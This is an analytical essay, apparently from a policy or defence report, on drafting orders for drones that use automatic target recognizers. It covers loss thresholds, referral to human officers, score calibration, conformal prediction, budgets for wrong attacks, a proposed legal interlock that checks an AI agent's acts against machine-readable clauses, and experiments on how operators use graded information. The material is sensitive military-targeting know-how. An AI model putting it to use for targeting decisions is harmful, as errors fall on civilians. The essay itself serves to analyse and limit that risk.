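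The objection is right about the inputs, but an error close to the line between attacking and referring does little damage. At 98.0%, the expected loss is equivalent to 0.39 missed tanks for attacking and 0.3 for referring, so the wrong choice adds only 0.09 on average. Far from the line, a mistake can add 17. The staff can therefore use rough figures if they also check whether a reasonable change in each one would change the answer. If using the pessimistic end of the interval changes "attack" to "refer", they should write "refer".

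Operators don't need to see the percentages here either. The staff can turn the bands into limits on traffic:

| Cell (invented data) | Attack if civilian vehicles per tank are below | Hold if they are above |
|---|---|---|
| A: short range, open ground | 2.7 | 420 |
| B: short range, clutter | 0.6 | 93 |
| C: long range, open ground | 0.6 | 99 |
| D: long range, clutter | 0.09 | 14 |

In the valley, cell A has 25 civilian vehicles per tank and D has 31, while B and C have no tanks. The order that follows has no "attack" in it at all:

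> On open ground within 2 km, refer declared tanks to the duty officer. Elsewhere, hold fire.

For every 1,000 civilian vehicles, the officer would receive about four declarations and find between three and four tanks. The commander can also see that the force gives up the chance to attack the ten or so tanks that the recognizer declares in D.

### When referrals pile up

A commander might try to recover those tanks by making referral less burdensome, for instance by putting more analysts on duty. If the penalty assigned to a referral falls to 0.1, the limit for holding fire drops to 10%, and declarations in cell D, which are 16% likely to be right, go to a person. But 1,000 civilian vehicles now produce about 64 referrals instead of four, and 50 of the 60 from cell D are civilian vehicles. At ten minutes each, the 64 referrals take more than ten hours to review. Five drones that each observe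 1,000 vehicles a day would need more than two analysts working around the clock, even if the referrals arrived evenly.

Referrals won't arrive evenly, and a queue increases the loss from each one because tanks drive away while the referrals wait. If that loss rises to 0.6, the formula has the drone hold below 60% and attack above 97%, so the range it refers to the duty officer shrinks at both ends. The drone would refer a declaration with a 98% chance of being right in the morning, but attack without referring it in the afternoon because the officer was busy.

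This is formally correct if L is still 20 and the tank really will be gone before an analyst can check it. But it is dangerous as a rule in an order, because a staff could relax its own standard by leaving an analyst's desk empty. An attack that went unchecked only because the force had planned for too few people would also be hard to defend, given the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The order should require the force to hold fire when no answer comes, and should keep the attack limit fixed however long the queue is. An overload will then lead to missed tanks, which gives the commander a reason to find more analysts if those tanks matter enough.

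Referral is also worth less when the person errs. Imagine that the duty officer wrongly confirms one in ten of the civilian vehicles referred and rejects one in twenty of the tanks. In cell A with 50 civilian vehicles per tank, the loss from referring rises to

> 0.3 + (0.217 × 10% × 20) + (0.783 × 5%) = 0.77

Referral is only slightly better than holding fire, which has an expected loss of 0.78. If the officer wrongly confirmed 11% of the civilian vehicles, holding fire would be better. The officer's error rates have to be measured on declarations the recognizer has already made, because a truck that looks like a tank to software may look like one to a person too. Only experiments with operators can establish these rates, and anyone who writes an order that relies on referral without them is assuming that the officer makes no mistakes.

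### Minimum scores

An order could instead set a minimum for the score that the drone already computes, such as "attack only if the score is at least 95%". The score is appealing because it varies from object to object, so it can keep information that averaging over a test cell loses. For example, a clear side view of a tank and a glimpse of its turret may fall in the same cell but get very different scores.

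A recognizer's score can be read as a probability only if the recognizer is calibrated, so that about 95% of the objects it scores at 95% for "tank" are tanks. Testers check this by grouping objects with similar scores and counting the tanks in each group. If 200 objects have scores averaging 95% but only 150 of them (75%) are tanks, the recognizer is overconfident by 20 points in that group.

Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that many modern networks were overconfident, and that a correction called temperature scaling often removed most of the problem. It uses a single number, the temperature, chosen to fit fresh test data. With two classes and a temperature of 2, the correction takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 99% (odds of 99 to 1) becomes about 91% (10 to 1).

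Even a calibrated score depends on the mix of vehicles. If half of the calibration vehicles were tanks, then on a road with 50 civilian vehicles per tank, a vehicle would need a score of 99.97% to have a 98.5% chance of being a tank. The charge of false precision is fully justified here. A score of 99.97% means that only about one in 3,300 objects with that score would be a civilian vehicle in the calibration mix, and the testers showed the recognizer only 400 civilian vehicles in cell A. That is too few to establish how strict an order with a minimum score of 99.97% would be.

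The correction fails when conditions change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues altered images by increasing amounts and found that every method they tried gave worse probabilities as the changes grew. Calibrating the Air Force's experimental recognizer on its original images, which were taken at a slant, would not have shown how to correct its scores for images taken from overhead.

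### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, gives a guarantee even if the scores aren't calibrated. It needs only the order in which the recognizer ranks objects.

To limit false declarations to 1%, testers take 399 civilian vehicles that the developer didn't use for training and rank them by the score the recognizer gives each for being a tank. The drone may then declare a vehicle a target only if that vehicle scores higher than the fourth-highest of the 399. If the next civilian vehicle comes from the same pool, it is equally likely to take any of the 400 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top four is 4 in 400, or 1%.

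With only 30 vehicles in cell D, even a threshold at the highest score can guarantee only a rate of at most 1 in 31, or 3.2%. The method could guarantee a lower rate only if the drone stopped declaring targets. Unlike a minimum score of 95%, the method shows when there is too little evidence.

Testers can rank tanks in the same way, so that the software can list every class it cannot rule out. An order could allow attack when the list contains only "tank", require referral to a person when it contains both "tank" and "civilian vehicle", and require the drone to hold when it contains only "civilian vehicle". An empty list means that the object resembles neither group, and that case should also go to a person.

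The guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of 399 vehicles. For about 43% of such sets, the threshold would let through more than 1% of civilian vehicles. To be at least 95% sure of staying below 1%, the staff would have to use the highest of the 399 scores as the threshold, which is much like requiring a test with no errors. The guarantee also doesn't account for the base rate. With a 90% detection rate, a 1% false-alarm rate and 50 civilian vehicles per tank, only 64% of tank declarations would be correct.

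Above all, the next vehicle must come from the same pool as the calibration vehicles. If the staff know that the valley has more long-range traffic than the test did, they can give the long-range calibration vehicles more weight. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) describes this method. Weighting cannot correct for snow when none of the 399 vehicles stood in snow.

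### Who may lower the threshold

A single number is easy to change, and somebody will want to change it on a day with few targets. Suppose that the invented drone observes four tanks and 200 civilian vehicles in cell A. If the recognizer's errors follow the simple curve from the search-munition models, lowering the threshold until it detects 95% of tanks instead of 90% raises the false declaration rate from 0.5% to about 1.05%. On average, that adds 0.2 attacks on tanks and 1.1 on civilian vehicles. Most of the total attacks would still be on tanks, but more than five in six of the added attacks would be on civilian vehicles.

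A staff officer who wants to lower a threshold should therefore have to report what the added declarations contain, not just the new average. The order can name the threshold and the software version, and state that the permission ends if either changes without the signature of the commander who approved it. A determined commander could still make the change, but someone would have to make a new decision and record it. Judging by the officers' account of Lavender, that step seems to have been missing there.

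### NATO's identity categories

Armed forces have turned probabilities into graded labels for decades, mainly to identify aircraft and ships. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), also known as STANAG 4162, sets out how to combine evidence from several sources and choose an identity category. A newer edition has replaced it. NATO forces use categories such as friend, neutral, suspect and hostile, and commanders can attach different rules to each.

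The process starts with a declaration from one source, such as a radar or a coded radio reply. According to *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, many sensors first make a hard decision on whether to declare anything, sometimes after smoothing over several attempts. A table called the source probability matrix then turns the declaration into a set of probabilities. According to Bodenmüller, each entry gives the chance that the source makes a particular declaration when the object truly belongs to a particular class. A second table links the classes that a sensor can tell apart to the basic classes used throughout the process.

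The first table is a confusion matrix with proportions instead of counts, so each test cell needs its own table. A system that stored one table for all conditions would have the same flaw as the pooled error rate, even if its later calculations were correct.

The process then applies Bayes' rule. Take a declaration in cell B, which is 40 times as likely for a tank as for a civilian vehicle, and add a patrol report that is 20 times as likely for a tank. With 50 civilian vehicles per tank, the odds are

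> (40 × 20) ÷ 50 = 16

That is a probability of 94%. If the staff called everything above 98.5% "hostile" and everything from 30% to 98.5% "suspect", the vehicle would be "suspect", and the rules of engagement might require a closer look before an attack. Both limits are invented for this example, and a force has to choose its own.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the sources are independent, but two drones with the same recognizer are not. The 2009 edition has a chapter on dependent sources, so the drafters were at least familiar with the problem.

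Categories are quick to read and allies can share them, but they drop information. "Suspect" covers both 31% and 98%, so a pilot with time for only one closer look can't tell from the label which vehicle to choose. The category also depends on who filled in the tables. *User-oriented Bayesian identification and its configuration* (Krüger and Ziegler, 2008) calls the process effective and proposes an approach to configuring it that starts from its operational users. This approach is sensible because an officer who has never seen the assumed base rate may think "hostile" reflects only what the sensor observed, when it also reflects a guess about how much of the traffic is hostile.

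### A budget for wrong attacks

None of these orders limits the total harm. A commander could do that by capping the expected number of wrong attacks, for example at 0.1 per mission, or an average of one in ten missions. While the drone has permission to attack, each civilian vehicle it observes adds its cell's false declaration rate to a running total. When the total reaches 0.1, the permission ends.

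The budget runs out after 20 civilian vehicles in A, five in B or C, or one in D. If the drone may attack in every cell, the valley's mix of traffic would use up the budget at about the second vehicle. If it may attack only in A, vehicles in the other cells use none of the budget, which then lasts for about 200 vehicles across the valley. A drafter can therefore use the budget to measure the benefit of restricting attacks to certain cells.

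The drone can keep this count itself, though it will miss a few vehicles and may count others twice. If the software can't count reliably, the staff can convert the budget into a time limit, using a high estimate of traffic. At ten civilian vehicles an hour in A, a budget of 0.1 lasts two hours, or just over half an hour if that cell's false declaration rate is at its upper limit.

Like a danger-close distance, the budget is a tolerated risk set in advance as a number, and it has similar weaknesses. It limits the expected number of wrong attacks, not the actual number, so a mission with a budget of 0.1 still has a 9.5% chance of at least one. Thirty drones with budgets of 0.1 each have a combined budget of three wrong attacks, which the commander may never have intended. The commander should set the total first, and the staff should then divide it among the drones.

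An officer may also treat the budget as an allowance, and accept a doubtful target because the drone has used only half of its 0.1 by the afternoon. But the legal duty to verify applies to every attack, and an unused budget is no evidence about the vehicle on the screen. It is safest to use the budget only as an additional reason to stop. A second rule can cover problems the budget doesn't account for by requiring all drones with the same software to hold fire after one confirmed wrong attack until the staff have found the cause. The others are likely to repeat the mistake.

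### Permissions that expire

A permission with an expiry date suits a recognizer that has passed some tests but not enough. During a trial period, the drone could refer every declaration to a person while the staff count how many are right. This directly measures the probability that a declaration is right, with the real traffic and weather.

Checking a modest standard takes a manageable number of declarations. If 62 in a row prove right, the staff can be 95% confident that more than 95.2% of declarations are right, as L = 20 requires when there is no referral. For 98.5%, they need 199 in a row. Where only 78% of declarations are right, as in cell A with 50 civilian vehicles per tank, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the first ten will be wrong, so the staff would quickly know that they shouldn't lift the referral requirement.

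A measured error rate holds only while the traffic, the season and the software stay roughly the same, so any permission based on it should expire. It must expire by default, because if it continues until somebody objects, staff will postpone the review whenever they are busy.

The Pentagon's counter-drone memo of September 2026 includes interim and time-limited approvals and is meant to speed up fielding. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that officials who review requests must treat any delay as an operational risk. Vincent also reports that the November version has them record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The correction mainly changed which lawyers handle the reviews.

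In the loss rule's terms, the memo draws attention to the losses from holding back, which some people might otherwise ignore. That is reasonable, because a base without a working defence is also at risk. ExecutiveGov noted that commanders are also to weigh the risk of using the weapons. Still, an official who refuses permission must sign an explanation, while one who grants it too easily may learn of the mistake only after an accident.

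To avoid waste, officials must also reuse earlier test data and approvals for comparable decisions, but services must still repeat a weapons safety review if a material change creates a new risk. For a recognizer, it is hard to decide what counts as comparable. A counter-drone system that rarely mistakes birds for drones over a desert base might make that mistake much more often beside a coastal gull colony, even with the same hardware and software.

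The memo does not change the rules for use, which include those under a federal law on protecting certain facilities from drones, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. For bases in the United States, those rules leave much to the commander's judgment. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on guidance from December 2025, says commanders have the discretion to defend their airspace "against all manner of UAS threats".

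### Orders that software checks

Several of these orders are too long for a card but easy for a computer to apply. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a general design for this, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Most of it concerns AI agents in business and government, but one part covers armed forces.

A planner would write the mission order in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with machine-readable clauses. Each clause gives a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice that must be given. The force loads the clauses into the drone before launch. Before the drone carries out an act, a component called the legal interlock checks it against the clauses and allows, denies or escalates it. An escalated act goes to a named commander, and the drone may then do only what the commander approves. For some types of attack,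 several officers would have to agree.

The clauses would also limit the area, the time and the classes of target, and the drone would lose its authority at those limits even if it had lost contact. An unauthorised change to the software could also end its authority. The conditions, the three outcomes and the expiry dates would then share one mechanism, and a tired officer would find it harder to relax them informally.

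The interlock would enforce the order but wouldn't correct the recognizer. If the recognizer declares a bus to be a tank inside the permitted area and before the deadline, a clause that permits attacks on declared tanks would allow the attack. The staff would have to write the test cells, the traffic limits and the referral band into the clauses, along with the uncertainties in those figures. Blycha and colleagues leave judgments about distinguishing civilians from lawful targets to the commander and the legal officer, and warn that badly drafted clauses can do more harm than they prevent.

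They also concede that the system can't make a commander think about the attacks escalated for approval. If a commander approves them without looking, the system records the approval and the commander's name, but the attacks go ahead. An overloaded duty officer would therefore be as much of a problem under this design as when approvals are given by telephone.

AULA is still an untested design. The paper's military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and the authors leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They still have to specify the system formally, describe the attacks it must withstand and measure how much delay it adds to each decision. Simulations are under way on a supercomputer to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without AULA, but the authors have not reported results.

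## How operators use graded information

A drafter who chooses a conditional or graded permission over a yes-or-no one assumes that people under pressure will do better with the finer information. It can't hurt someone who uses it ideally, but operators are tired, busy and sometimes frightened. Psychologists have tested parts of the assumption since the 1980s, mostly with displays that show people how far to trust an aid.

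Experiments on how operators use graded information mix three questions: whether operators understand the number they are shown, whether they rely on the aid more when it is more likely to be right and less when it is more likely to be wrong, and whether they make fewer wrong decisions. A good result on either of the first two doesn't establish the third.

Suppose an operator correctly understands that 78% of the invented recognizer's declarations in cell A (short range, open ground) are right. In 2003, the psychologist James Bliss described a common habit called probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the share of alarms they believe to be right. Out of 100 declarations, an operator with this habit would attack 78. If the operator can't tell the right declarations from the wrong ones, the attacks will hit about 17 civilian vehicles, and about 17 tanks will escape. If a wrong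 attack counts as much as 20 missed tanks, the total loss is equivalent to about 360 missed tanks, compared with 78 for never firing.

### Telling people how reliable an aid is

The earliest work on weapons concerned a device that soldiers use to avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of a Canadian defence research project, Bryant (2009) wrote that soldiers seem to have difficulty relying on such a device appropriately.

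Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an identification aid is. Twenty-four students at the University of Toronto decided whether to shoot at soldiers in a simulation, with and without the aid. In one aided condition, a target that gave no reply was an enemy 67% of the time; in the other, 80%. The researchers told half of the participants these figures.

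If a silent target has a 67% chance of being an enemy, the odds are 2 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. Someone with the better aid therefore needs half as much visual evidence before firing, whatever weight they give to the two kinds of mistake. The researchers compared how readily each person fired with the best possible level, which they calculated from the share of enemies and the payoffs. They separately measured how well each person told enemies from friends.

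Participants who knew the figures adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately than those who didn't. This is good evidence about reliance but weaker evidence about final decisions, because a person can choose a better threshold for firing without getting better at telling friend from foe.

Participants who thought the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief in its reliability did not correlate with reliance. Other experiments had different results. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey found that perceived reliability did predict how often people responded to alarms. If a staff briefs its operators on error rates and then quizzes them, the quiz shows only whether they remember the briefing, not how they will use the aid.

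A reliability figure given in a briefing also goes out of date when conditions change. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, whose full study appeared in 2011 as *Beyond Identity*, displayed the aid's reliability during the task and varied the format. According to Bryant's account of the early results, people told friend from foe better when the display showed reliability by degrading a graphic. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with the identification instead of showing it separately.

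Telling operators about an aid's limitations can't replace the information it lacks. Some armies give soldiers a map of friendly positions, which is always slightly out of date. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) reports simulations in which a ten-second delay made the map less useful whether or not people knew about the delay. Similarly, an operator who learns that the recognizer's false declaration rate in cell D is 10% can hold fire there, but still can't tell which declarations are wrong.

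The Toronto group and the Canadian defence laboratory later studied software that draws a box around possible targets in a rifle sight. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers looked for simulated people in an immersive virtual environment, with and without such software. The software was more likely to detect one kind of person than another, so a box was also a clue to which kind of person it contained.

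Justin Hollands described the programme's results in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. Soldiers were much better at finding targets with the boxes than without them, and those who knew the direction of the software's bias were more likely to identify targets accordingly. Hollands's colleague Greg Jamieson concluded that an aid needn't be perfect if its users know how reliable it is.

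That conclusion goes further than the reported results. Following the software's bias when identifying targets helps only if the mix of people matches the one the user has in mind. A soldier who knows only that the software "favours enemies" may trust the boxes it draws as much in a crowded market as on an empty front line, although far more of the boxes in the market will be around civilians.

### Soldiers who deferred to the display at long range

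*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) describes an experiment that displayed an uncertain threat estimate directly above the target. Thirty-six active-duty American soldiers took part, and the analysis included 29 of them. In virtual reality, a virtual soldier walked briskly down a street towards the participant, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the virtual soldier was a friend or an enemy, while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

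In every condition, each soldier had a box around him. One condition showed only the box. Another added a bar above it that filled up as the estimated chance that he was an enemy rose, and a third used a row of ten dots in the same way. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the soldier came closer. The researchers expected both displays to reduce errors, and expected the dots to do best because earlier research had found that people understand "8 out of 10" better than "80%".

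They found little evidence that the displays changed the overall error rate. Differences appeared when the camouflage was clear, meaning that the pattern was entirely friendly or entirely enemy:

| Participant's answer and display | Wrong when the target started at 50 m | Wrong when it started at 75 m |
|---|---|---|
| "Enemy", box only | 10% | 18% |
| "Enemy", bar | 10% | 39% |
| "Enemy", dots | 5% | 33% |
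| "Friendly", box only | 34% | 38% |
| "Friendly", bar | 27% | 39% |
| "Friendly", dots | 28% | 37% |

A wrong "enemy" answer means shooting a friendly soldier. With the box alone, participants were cautious about giving that answer, which the researchers attribute to military training. At the longer distance, this caution disappeared with both the bar and the dots. At face value, the figures imply that about one in three "enemy" answers was then wrong, compared with fewer than one in five without the bar or dots.

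These figures are less reliable than they appear. The 39% for "enemy" answers is printed with an interval of 1% to 22%, so at least one of those numbers is wrong. The intervals for 18% and 33% overlap. The researchers compared "enemy" with "friendly" answers within each display but did not directly test whether the displays made "enemy" answers worse.

Gardony and colleagues interpret the pattern as greater trust in the display when the target was hard to see. Such trust is reasonable, but the estimate was also least accurate when the target was far away. The invented recognizer also has its worst error rates at long range. Under an order that refers long-range declarations to a person, that person has to catch the software's errors in the conditions where these soldiers seem to have deferred to it most. The results don't show whether the soldiers misread the bar and dots or understood them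 and gave them too much weight.

### Alarms with more than two states

Most alarms are either on or off. A likelihood alarm adds at least one level in between, such as an amber light for "possibly" and a red one for "probably", much as "refer" falls between "hold" and "attack". Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, had people keep a moving target centred while also deciding whether four numbers on a screen came from a fault. An automatic monitor signalled how likely a fault was, using colours or synthetic speech. People made better decisions with the graded alarm than with a two-state one, but only when the workload was high. The experiment had only four participants, so it is better read as a pilot.

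*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) reports a larger test, with 60 paid participants in a simulated chemical plant. The participants calculated and placed orders for supplies while an automatic system inspected a container every eight seconds. For half of them, the system gave either a red alarm or no alert. For the other half, it split the same alerts into a few red alarms, of which 88% were right, and many amber warnings, which were right less often. Half of each group could also click to see the raw data, which showed whether the system was right.

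| In each block of 100 containers | Two-state system: alarm | Three-level system: alarm | Three-level system: warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 68 | 16 | 52 |
| Acted on, when nobody could check | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Acted on without checking, when people could check | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People used the levels. When they couldn't check the containers, the three-level group made fewer wrong decisions, counting both needless repairs and missed faults. When they could check, that advantage disappeared because everybody looked at most of the doubtful containers. The three-level group did better at placing orders in both cases, so the grading saved them attention. They also reported more trust in their system.

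At these rates, a participant with three levels would check about 54 containers per block, a modest reduction from about 63 for a participant with two states. The hypothetical duty officer with 64 referrals would need a far larger reduction to clear the queue.

Participants who could check acted on about ten of the 16 red alarms without checking. If those alarms were typical, one or two of the ten were false. This was a reasonable risk, because participants lost two points for a needless repair, the same as for a missed fault. If the penalty for a needless repair had been 20 times as large, they should have checked every red alarm. The experiment gives no evidence that people would make this adjustment themselves. Whoever weighs the losses therefore has to set the level at which a declaration becomes "red" in a graded permission. An engineer who sets that level to keep the screen tidy may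 in effect be authorizing attacks.

Other experiments on likelihood alarms have had mixed results. Unlike Sorkin and colleagues, Bustamante found benefits in 2008 even when the workload was low. Clark, Peyton and Bustamante found in 2009 that a likelihood alarm with a very low first threshold did no better than a two-state alarm that missed many events. High workload may also make people defer more to automation. Aviators working on tracking and resource-management tasks complied with the automation more often as their workload rose, and their stated trust in it was a poor predictor of whether they used it.

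### Probabilities and advice about icy roads

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) came closer to comparing a number with an instruction. In its three experiments, students played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night the manager could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if they froze, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. All participants saw a forecast of the overnight low. Some also saw the probability of freezing, and some received advice on whether to salt, similar to an official warning.

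Participants with probabilities made better decisions overall, salting more often when it was needed and less often when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecast more, and when forecasts became less accurate, their willingness to act fell less than that of participants who had only a temperature. Because these experiments measured the final decision directly, they are the strongest evidence that ordinary people can use a numerical probability.

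They are also a weaker argument against yes-or-no orders than they first seem. If an adviser knows the costs and sets the threshold correctly, a manager who obeys every night will do as well as one who calculates perfectly from the probability. Advice can produce worse results than this because people are free to ignore it, and may do so after a few false alarms. A soldier has less freedom to ignore an order. Part of the benefit of showing probabilities may therefore be that it persuades people to do what a good rule would have told them to do anyway, and an army has other ways to achieve that.

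The comparison also favours the number because every night had the same costs and the students could learn from many nights of results. A drone operator may face errors with different consequences within one afternoon, and may never find out what was in a vehicle that was struck.

### Experiments from 2025

Recent military work has moved to command posts. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025) tested two ways to show a recognizer's uncertainty on a tactical map. One put the probabilities in a label beside each target, and the other showed them only when the user pointed at a dot. The researchers paused a simulated battle at decision points and assessed what users knew about the situation. Users knew more with the label than with the dot, partly because they couldn't overlook the probabilities.

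The researchers also write that leaders who see uncertainty displayed well can make sounder decisions. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from a test of what people understood, especially one with a small sample and only two designs. Gardony's soldiers had the estimate in front of them and did not make fewer errors overall.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) examined a different remedy, feedback intended to bring people's trust into line with what the aid can do. The feedback did not help them use the aid's advice more accurately, but making the aid more transparent by showing more of the basis for its advice did. If this carries over to targeting, an operator may learn more from seeing that a declared "tank" is half behind a wall at 3.5 km than from a reminder to be careful. An order that names range and clutter at least directs attention to the same facts.

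### What simulators leave out

The use of students as participants is the least serious obstacle to applying these results to combat. Gardony and colleagues tested soldiers and got the least encouraging result, although their task also differed from the others in many ways. Training might make soldiers better at using graded information, or it might give them habits, such as caution about the word "enemy", that a new display would disrupt.

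The low stakes in these experiments matter more. In the chemical plant study, participants lost two points for a wrong decision and earned about €17 on average. Gardony and colleagues added on-screen points and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first, and the average response time fell from 15.7 seconds in their previous experiment to 3.3 seconds. If points and a simulated threat can change behaviour that much, fear of death could change it more, and no simulator can establish in which direction.

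In one experiment that Bryant summarized, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether to engage the soldiers they met. They misidentified friends and neutrals as hostile somewhat more often when their instructions described a general threat, although the effect was marginal. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, found that uncertainty about identity cues also shifted the point at which people were willing to fire. Operators who expect an attack may therefore interpret "possible tank" more aggressively than the staff intended.

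Targets are also too common in experiments. The plant's alarm system gave an alert for 68% of containers, because a realistic rate would have made the sessions very long. In the invented valley, the recognizer declares about 7% of the vehicles it observes. People who wait a long time between alerts may pay less attention, and they get fewer chances to learn how often a declaration is right.

The reliability figures in the disclosure experiments were also correct, because the researchers had programmed the aid. A real staff has only an estimate with a wide interval, and a confidence score can be even less accurate, as with the Air Force's experimental recognizer. If disclosure makes people follow the stated figure more closely, a wrong figure will do more damage on the screen than in an annex. This is a reason to give operators conditions they can check and to keep doubtful percentages with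 the staff who know where they came from.

Tests outside the simulator are rare. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired live rounds while wearing goggles that dimmed their view. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was correct either 100% or 60% of the time. Poorer vision and a less reliable aid both affected friendly fire as expected. Neither had a significant effect on missed threats, and using the aid caused no practical delay. The targets did not shoot back, and twelve people are too few to detect small differences.

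Bryant's project cancelled its planned field evaluation. Most exercises are meant to train people, and their organizers were reluctant to change the plan to allow a controlled comparison. At one exercise in Florida in July 2008, the forward air controllers, who are among the main people identifying targets, helped run the event and contributed no data.

### The missing test of a written order

None of these experiments compared one written order with another. The reservists in the simulated village had rules of engagement, which distinguished friendly and neutral people from potentially hostile ones and governed when to fire. The researchers varied the strength of the cues and the expected threat, but not the form of the rules. The advice about salting roads resembled an instruction, but participants could decline it.

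A probability display and a conditional permission give the operator different tasks. With a display, the operator has to weigh a probability against the possible losses. With a conditional permission, the staff have already done this, and the operator has to judge whether a vehicle is within 4 km and clear of trees. Someone could be bad at the first task and good at the second, so the poor results with bars and dots and the good results with icy roads aren't evidence either way about conditional permissions.

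Researchers could run a direct test by giving trained operators the same recordings and recognizer, and randomly assigning each operator to the one-sentence order, the order with listed conditions, or the order to attack, refer or hold. They would then count the wrong attacks and missed tanks, and measure the time taken. If operators with the short order would attack 10% of civilian vehicles and those with the conditions 5%, the test would need about 430 civilian vehicles per order to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming all the answers are independent. Answers from the same person are rarely independent. If each operator judges 15 civilian vehicles and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the test would need about 1,035 vehicles, or 69 operators, per order. Three orders would take about 207 operators, seven times as many soldiers as in Gardony's analysis.

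Such an experiment should also record how often operators put a vehicle in the wrong cell, which none of the existing experiments measured. An order that distinguishes the cells helps only if operators rarely confuse them.
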